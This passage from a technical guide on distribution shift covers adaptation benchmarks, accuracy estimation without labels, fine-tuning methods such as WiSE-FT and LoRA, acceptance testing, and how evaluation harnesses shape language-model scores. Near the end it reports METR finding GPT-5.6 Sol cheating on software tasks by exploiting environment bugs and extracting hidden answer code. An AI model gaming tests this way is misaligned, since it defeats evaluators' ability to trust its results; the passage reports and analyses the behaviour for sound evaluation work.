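| FMoW: land use in later years, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 58.7% |
| iWildCam: animals at new cameras, F1 score | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
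| PovertyMap: wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 | not given |

On FMoW, additional satellite images from the deployment period raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points without labels and by 23.9 points with them. Labels helped much less on the two text datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tried them, adding 2.2 and 2.8 points.

The comparison also depends on how well the engineer does ordinary training. On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 7 points higher than ordinary training without data augmentation, which reached only 70.8%, but 4 points lower than ordinary training with augmentation. The augmentation needed no deployment images, and it included random colour changes that imitate the different stains hospitals use on tissue. Results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for ordinary training.

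Faulty code probably does not explain the poor results. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches, and every method they tried there except CORAL beat ordinary training. A method's success on sketches is therefore weak evidence that it will work at a new hospital. If anything, their protocol favoured the methods, because they chose settings using labelled examples from a third group of hospitals, regions or cameras, and many engineers would not have such examples.

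Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to vary class proportions systematically, which WILDS had not done. They took 56 pairs of source and deployment data from 14 collections of images, text and tables, and resampled the deployment data to change the class proportions by different amounts. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs, using 13 adaptation methods. With little or no change in proportions, the methods often beat ordinary training. With the most severe change, recalibration, Tent and all the other popular methods except Noisy Student did worse than ordinary training on average.

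Garg and colleagues recovered most of these losses with two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Resample the source data so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, predict the classes of the deployment examples and resample them so that the predicted classes are equally common too.
3. Run the adaptation method for one pass on the resampled data, and repeat from step 2.
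4. At the end, estimate the true class proportions in deployment and adjust the predicted probabilities to fit, as in the flu example.

The resampling brings the two datasets closer to the same class proportions, which matching requires. The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions stayed the same. Recalibration and Tent with both corrections were often the best choices under the most extreme changes, and they also need little compute. Methods designed for changing proportions, such as a weighted version of DANN, did worse than the older methods with these corrections.

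No method was best everywhere. For text, ordinary training with only the final adjustment of probabilities gave the best overall result, so an engineer should try that before any adaptation method.

Some published gains may also come from using deployment labels to decide when to stop training. In RLSbench, stopping at the best deployment accuracy instead of the best source accuracy changed results by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data. An engineer without deployment labels can't expect that gain.

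In 2025 tests by Sheng and colleagues, most adaptation methods also failed to improve SigLIP on fine-grained classes. Ordinary training, or the unchanged model, should therefore be the default until a method beats it on labelled data.

### Accuracy on old data and on new data

Even if unlabelled inputs don't improve a model, they may help to estimate its accuracy or to choose between models. The starting point is a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line* after testing more than 3,000 models on source data and on shifted data. On many shifts, plotting each model's two accuracies against each other gave almost exactly a straight line, once both were transformed with the probit. The probit replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

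R² measures the fit and is 1 when every model is on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog and 0.984 for FMoW. Changing the architecture, the size of the training set or the length of training moved models along the line but not off it.

A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each of two classes has bell-curve features with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

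Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a point. If the shift multiplies the means by α and all standard deviations by γ, the expression in brackets is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier. All classifiers therefore lie on one line with slope α/γ. If the shift changes the shape of the covariance instead, different classifiers lose different amounts.

When deployment accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy across models, an engineer can pick the model with the best source accuracy and expect it to be among the best in deployment. But a high R² across models of very different quality isn't enough to rank two models half a point apart. Source accuracy alone also isn't enough to predict deployment accuracy, because the slope and height of the line differ between shifts and estimating them requires labelled deployment data.

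### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, and plotted this agreement on source data against agreement on deployment data. Where the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, and usually on nearly the same line. The basic method is:

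1. Run several networks on held-out source inputs and on unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. Compute how often each pair agrees on each set, and apply the probit.
3. Fit a line through the pairs, and stop if the fit is poor.
4. Put each network's source accuracy through the same line to estimate its accuracy in deployment.

For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.706, so its estimated probit on ImageNet-V2 is 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, which corresponds to 66% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 64%.

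A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks. The table gives its average error in percentage points.

| Deployment data | R² of the agreement line | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
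| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

A poor fit is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a close fit is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10, the agreements were almost perfectly linear, but their line had a slope of 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracies, and the error was nearly 4 points. An estimate with an error of this size can detect a large loss of accuracy but can't confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points, which is all that many repairs in this field achieve.

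An engineer with only one network can use copies saved during its training in place of independent networks. Doing so gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. The method works only for neural networks, since the agreement and accuracy lines did not match for other kinds of models.

### Shifts that break or reverse the relation

Model accuracies on Camelyon17 fit the accuracy line poorly. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one, so source accuracy is almost no help in choosing between them. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as expected from the bell-curve argument.

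Test-time adaptation can restore the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested seven adaptation methods and found that Tent raised the R² of this relationship on Camelyon17 from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, Tent cut the error of the agreement-based accuracy estimate from 11.99 to 2.34 points. They trace these improvements to the features just before the final classifier. Tent raised the cosine similarity between the class means for clean and noisy images from 0.69 to 0.99, so the remaining shift was mostly a change of scale.

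This offers a way to choose learning rates and batch sizes for adaptation, which *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* found hard. Networks adapted with different settings fell on the same line, so an engineer can adapt each candidate on held-out source inputs and keep the one with the highest estimated deployment accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the chosen networks' accuracy was less than 1 point below that of the best available. However, Kim and colleagues found that networks can fit the line closely even when adaptation lowers their accuracy. Deciding whether to adapt at all is also harder than choosing settings, because on shifts like Gaussian noise the estimate is unreliable for the unadapted network.

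The relation between source and deployment accuracy can even reverse, so that the models with the best source accuracy do worst in deployment. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong training labels with a misleading shortcut. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and added random label noise to half of the images. Among networks that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, higher source accuracy went with lower deployment accuracy. The relation stayed positive with clean labels, and was positive but weaker with noisy labels when training stopped before a perfect fit.

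Most datasets have far less than 50% label noise, but in a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding training data with noisy labels raised source accuracy and lowered deployment accuracy. An engineer whose model fits every training label, including some known to be wrong, should not use source accuracy to choose between models for shifted data.

None of these estimates can detect a change in the right answers. If everyone started calling cats "dogs", the networks would agree as often as before and the agreement line would not move. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm, like Schneider and colleagues' error estimate, also misses such a change when it runs without labels. With deployment labels, the alarm would detect the change, and its limit on false alarms would hold assuming only that the examples are independent and the loss has a fixed range.

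## Fine-tuning and testing on labelled deployment examples

Labels from deployment can reveal things that unlabelled inputs can't, such as whether the right answers have changed. An engineer usually has few of these labels and needs them both to adapt the model and to test whether the adapted model is better.

### Dividing the labels

A network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs. When an engineer uses a set of examples to choose between candidate models, the chosen model's score on that set also tends to be too high. Suppose eight fine-tuned versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the engineer scores each on a separate sample of 100 examples. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the eight scores will average about 86%. Scoring every version on the same examples reduces this effect, because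 the versions share many mistakes, but doesn't remove it.

With 1,000 labelled examples, a reasonable split is 400 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 500 for a final test. Near-duplicates, such as several scans of one patient, should stay in the same part. The labelled inputs should also be a random sample of what the system receives, since a clinic that tests only coughing patients gets no flu labels for the rest.

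The number of training examples needed varies widely by task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. Accuracy improved with just 50 examples on some tasks, but barely changed on others until the model had trained on many more. It tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict which tasks the model would learn quickly.

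Je and Raffel's method predicts this from 32 labelled examples, drawn from the tenth of inputs on which the model is least confident. It computes the gradient for each example and measures how well the gradients align. If they point in similar directions, the examples teach similar things and a few should be enough. From the alignment, the method predicts A, the average share of the possible gain across data sizes on a logarithmic scale, and then estimates the share reached at any one size as

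share of the gain = s^((1 − A)/A)

where s runs from 0 to 1 along that scale. About 70 examples is halfway to 5,000, so s = 0.5. A task with A = 0.8 would already have 84% of its gain there, and a task with A = 0.4 only 35%. The alignment had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured data efficiency, so it is a rough guide. A simpler check is to fine-tune on half of the training examples and then on all of them. If the second half adds little, further labels are more useful in the test.

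### Retraining the last layer when the features are sound

Sometimes a network's early layers compute the right features, but the final classifier gives them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 73.8% on its worst combination of bird and background. When it was tested on birds against a plain grey background, its worst score was 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

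Their remedy keeps the network and replaces its classifier:

1. Take labelled examples that the network did not train on, with equal numbers from each group (here, each combination of bird and background).
2. Compute their features once with the frozen network.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the features, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the classifiers' weights.

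The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Models predict hair colour in CelebA, the logical relation between two sentences in MultiNLI, and whether a comment is toxic in CivilComments.

| Dataset | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

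The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. If deployment had the same proportions, the new Waterbirds classifier would make more mistakes overall than the old one. Balancing the groups makes sense when the rare combinations become common in deployment, or when errors on them are more serious.

Retraining only the last layer helps less when the shift damages the features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50's last layer on ordinary photographs plus copies with altered textures, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 39.8% to 40.7%. Training the whole network on the same images gave 45.7%.

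### Choosing layers by the kind of shift

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of layers at a time on a small labelled deployment set and froze the rest. Training the first block worked best on corrupted images, contrary to the usual advice to train the last layers. A middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables. The last layer worked best when the relation between features and answers changed.

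| Shift | Unadapted | All layers trained | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, labels reversed | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| CelebA, groups rebalanced | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

In the reversed set, which is a concept shift, class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on.

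A two-layer network shows why the location matters. Let it compute v · φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v the last, and φ sets negative values to zero. If a corruption turns every input x into Ax and A has an inverse, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly:

v · φ(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · φ(Bx)

If the inputs stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv is enough. Lee and colleagues proved that changing only the other layer can fail in each case. With few labels, training all the layers can also do worse than training only the right one, because the extra trainable weights let the network fit chance patterns in the sample.

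Two real-world shifts followed the same pattern. On tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), a vision transformer scored 86.2% unadapted, 92.3% with all layers trained and 95.6% with only its patch-embedding layer trained. Lighting differs between hospitals, so the shift resembles a corruption. On satellite images from other regions (FMoW), where buildings differ in shape and spacing, the model scored 35.5% unadapted, 38.9% with all layers trained and 44.9% with only the last three blocks trained. Training only the embedding layer gained just 0.5 points.

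An engineer who doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred can train each block in a separate run and keep the version that scores best on validation examples. Auto-RGN needs only one run. It divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gives layers with higher ratios higher learning rates. It scored 81.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about halfway between the scores from training all layers and training only the best block. The advantage of training a single block shrank as the labelled set grew, so the choice of what to train matters less with thousands of labels.

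### Training the classifier first

Fine-tuning every layer can fit the new examples but make the model less accurate on other data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced this loss of accuracy to updating all the layers together while the classifier is still poor.

Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and the early layers already compute exactly that feature. A new final layer multiplies it by v, which starts at 0 and should end at 1. All the fine-tuning examples happen to have x₂ = 0. In small steps, full fine-tuning raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together, until their product is 1. This happens at v ≈ 0.79 and a weight of about 1.27. The weight on x₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the network now computes

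1.00x₁ + 0.79x₂

The fine-tuned model is right on every training example but 21% too low on x₂. Training only v would have given v = 1 and correct answers everywhere. Full fine-tuning after that would not change the features, because there would be no error to correct.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts. They fine-tuned networks on one dataset, then tested them on new examples of the same kind and on shifted ones.

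| Layers trained | Same kind of data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Classifier only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Classifier first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when Kumar and colleagues stopped full fine-tuning early, at a point chosen using the shifted test data, it reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the classifier. But on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles its source data, full fine-tuning reached 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for training only the classifier.

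When the deployment sample is small, the "shifted data" are whatever it misses, such as a rare type of patient or next winter's weather. The problem is worst when the task needs a new classifier with random starting weights. A model that keeps its classes already has a trained classifier, but retraining that classifier before fine-tuning the rest of the model takes little compute.

### Averaging the old and new weights

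Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repaired such damage after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original model with the same weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

In "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models", Wortsman et al. fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and averaged its weights with those of the original model. They tested the result on ImageNet and five shifted datasets, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The coefficient α sets the fine-tuned model's share of the average, and they recommend α = 0.5 when nothing suggests a better value. The average is a single model, so it takes no more computation to run than the fine-tuned model alone.

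| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the data it used but lowered it by 4.8 points elsewhere. Averaging kept the gain and more than recovered the loss. Measuring accuracy only on the fine-tuning data would have missed the drop. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted collections differed by as much as 8 points.

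Averaging works because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and ends fairly close to them. The average of two networks trained from separate random starts is usually no better than chance. The original model also needs a working classifier for the same classes. Where it had none, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trained only the classifier, then fine-tuned the whole model from that point, and averaged the two resulting models. A network with batch normalisation needs recalibration after averaging.

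Trying several values of α requires no further training, only scoring each resulting model on the examples set aside for choosing α. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of an early and a late version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, trained on mathematics. The resulting model had the early version's variety of answers and the late version's accuracy on a single attempt.

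### Low-rank updates and forgetting in language models

Engineers often adapt language models with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here α is a fixed scale, unrelated to the mixing weight above, and the rank r limits the size of B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

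In 2025 experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the LoRA weights, and sometimes when batches were large. To match full fine-tuning, LoRA had to be applied to all layers, not only attention, and its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, gives LoRA's computation as about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

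It is less clear whether LoRA also protects old abilities. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model BERT learned several tasks in turn. It lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so it must have learned less with LoRA to begin with.

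The difference in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA disappeared when both learned equally well. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 191 medical exam questions and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning, and learned 193 and forgot 286 with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports similar forgetting for both. It suggests that LoRA protects more against forgetting when the new task is far from what the model can already do, as code and mathematics were in earlier work.

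LoRA did worse in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with the smaller training set and 4.7 with the larger one. LoRA caused larger drops, including 11.1 and 14.1 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Mixing in an equal amount of general web text, a method called replay, cut the 1.9-point loss to 1.4 but also reduced what the model learned about the guidelines. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead adds a penalty to LoRA training that discourages changes likely to harm existing abilities.

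LoRA is a sensible default for a few hundred or thousand examples because it takes little compute and matches full fine-tuning at that size. The engineer still has to measure which abilities the model has lost.

### The acceptance test

Suppose the old model gets 80% of the 500 test examples right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. If the new model scores 83%, the two margins overlap, so the gain looks like it could be chance.

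But both models answered the same 500 questions, so only the answers that changed between right and wrong matter, as in the comparison of training and deployment code. Say the new model repairs 30 of the old errors and makes 15 new ones. The net gain is 15 answers, or 3 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 45 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 45 coin tosses, and the net result would have a standard error of √45, about 6.7. Then

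(30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.2 standard errors

By McNemar's test, equally good models would differ by at least this much in either direction about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Detecting small gains takes far more labels. If the models again disagree in this way on 9% of examples but the true gain is 1 point, the expected gain reaches two standard errors only at about 3,600 examples, and the engineer needs about 7,000 for an 80% chance of detecting it. A test on 500 examples will usually be inconclusive for gains this small.

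The engineer should set the acceptance rule before seeing the result, for example "at least 2 standard errors better, and at least 1 point", and test one candidate. If it fails and she changes the model, the old test examples have influenced her choice, so she needs new ones to test the next candidate.

### Checks before release

The average score on the test examples can improve even when the system gets worse in ways that matter to users, so four further checks should come before release.

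- **The old setting.** If the system will still receive old inputs, run the same paired comparison on held-out source data. A loss beyond the agreed tolerance calls for weight averaging, replay or keeping both models.
- **Subgroups.** The ordinary Waterbirds network averaged 98.1% while missing a quarter of its worst group. At 80% accuracy, a group with only 50 test examples has a margin of 11 points, so rare groups that matter need extra labels.
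- **Confidence.** As after recalibration, set any confidence thresholds again. Use the examples set aside for choosing, then check on the test examples how often answers above the threshold are right.
- **A later sample.** A random split mixes training and test examples from the same weeks, so it can't show whether the gain will last. Label some inputs that arrived after the training examples, and run both models on them while users still receive the old model's answers.

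The old model should stay ready to run after the release, together with its preprocessing, normalisation statistics and thresholds. LoRA makes this easy if the correction is kept in a separate file, since removing it restores the original weights. The engineer can then label a fresh sample each month, run both models on it, and go back to the old one if the new one is clearly worse.

"Clearly" should mean more than two standard errors, because repeated checks give repeated chances of a false alarm. If the models were equally good, a limit of two standard errors would trigger at least one needless return to the old model in about 24% of years, and a limit of three would do so in under 2%. But a stricter limit takes longer to catch a real decline. The lower limit is better where errors are dangerous and the old model is known to be safe, since a needless return loses only the gain from the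 repair.

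## Matching a capability evaluation to the deployed system

An acceptance test on labelled deployment examples measures the system that users will get. Decisions about language models often rest instead on capability evaluations, which developers or outside groups run under their own conditions. A language model's score depends on the prompt, the harness, the computing budget and the scoring rule, just as an image classifier's accuracy depends on how software resizes the photographs. The score therefore applies to the conditions of the evaluation, which differ from those of deployment.

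The right test conditions depend on the purpose of the evaluation. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator needs the highest score anyone could get from it, so the test should include useful tools, many attempts and weakened safeguards. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. Someone choosing a product for a hospital needs to predict how that product will behave, so the test should match the product, including its limits.

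### Memory, tools and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's makers tested the model with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

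| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best of six runs with each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the adapter added 35.9 points. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, with no clear trend. The maximum setting cost the least with both harnesses.

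OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

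OpenAI recommends running evaluations with these settings, which it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The company benefits from higher scores, but the advice is sound for anyone forecasting how those products will perform. The Standard harness is a closer match for software that discards the model's reasoning between requests, and it allows a fairer comparison between providers. ARC Prize now reports both results.

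Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

A low score also doesn't establish what a model can't do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reports 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, the official score was far below what the model can achieve. A test meant to measure the most a model can do gives only a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to run the model.

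Giving a model tools can change what an evaluation measures. In one ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

The harness does not always matter this much. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested an office agent that responds to events in email and project-management software, and counted the changes it made in those systems per run. The average ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across agent frameworks. Their samples were small, and they do not claim that models matter more than frameworks in general.

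### Prompts, answer formats and languages

A prompt that improves one system can harm another. Grynets and colleagues made the same configuration change in three deployments of a system that classifies what users want. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one, fell by 3.4 in another and stayed the same in the third. Evaluators therefore have to measure a prompt's effect in the system that will use it.

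The answer format can reverse a ranking. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other contained a single wrong word form. They either compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, or asked it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was correct. Chance is 50% in both formats.

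| Model, trained to follow instructions | Comparing probabilities | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 76.1% | 82.3% |

The second column is the relevant one for a chatbot that answers questions about grammar, and Gemma leads there by 25 points. Before such training, the largest models of six families averaged 81.9% when scored by probability and 70.1% when asked directly. Introducing each pair with a short statement in the language being tested raised the probability score to 84.0%. An English introduction raised it to 83.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the language of the prompt.

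The language of the task made a larger difference. When scored by probability, those untuned models averaged 97.9% in the seven languages most common on the web and 65.3% in the 36 rarest. An average over languages predicts performance in deployment only if users write in those languages in the same proportions as the evaluation.

A deployed product's high average score can also mask differences between languages. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) tested a digital receptionist at a financial institution on 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, yet 14 questions got different scores in different languages, and on one the gap was 9 points. This was a small pilot, and its automatic judge was imprecise, labelling some low-scoring answers "excellent".

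Reduced numerical precision has had a smaller effect, at most half a point for language models in the 8-bit tests described earlier.

### The number of attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task and gets k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 40% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, it will solve about 92% of tasks within five attempts. But if it always solves the same 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, five attempts still give 40%. Real models fall somewhere in between, so an engineer has to measure the effect of extra attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt score.

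A product benefits from extra attempts only if something can pick out the right answer. Programming tasks often allow this. In the experiments described earlier, running the public test examples helped select more correct programs. A customer who receives three different answers about a refund usually can't test which one is right. For that product, a score that counts any correct attempt is only an upper bound on how often customers will end up with the right answer.

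### The scoring rule

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, an estimate of how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run, as eWeek points out in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model the group had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

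| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

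Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast if users would reject a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. It is less suitable for measuring the most a model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Counting cheating as success can overstate what the model would achieve in real work, which may offer no such shortcut. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence than any of the three scoring rules. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in a deployed product with other instructions.

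Scoring rules can also make a percentage hard to interpret. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, because the score also depends on how many actions a player needs.

The weakest rule is to accept the system's own report of success. Code can install without an error message and still return the wrong results. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of database code that a language model had converted from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and found that 108 were correct when compared with a real Oracle database.

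### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Developers increasingly include exam-style questions in a model's training data, which can raise its score on exam-style tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leaking the test questions themselves, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. They propose giving every model the same further training before comparing them.

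They took 56 base models, which had no separate fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Then they fine-tuned each model for three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or about 600,000 mathematics examples, and tested it again. To compare models that had used different amounts of computation, they fitted

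A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in the original training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c is the point where models begin to do better than chance, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation.

The first two rows of the table give θ. For the other rows, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created an advantage by fine-tuning some of the older models, then checked that giving all of them the same further training removed it.

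| Comparison | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
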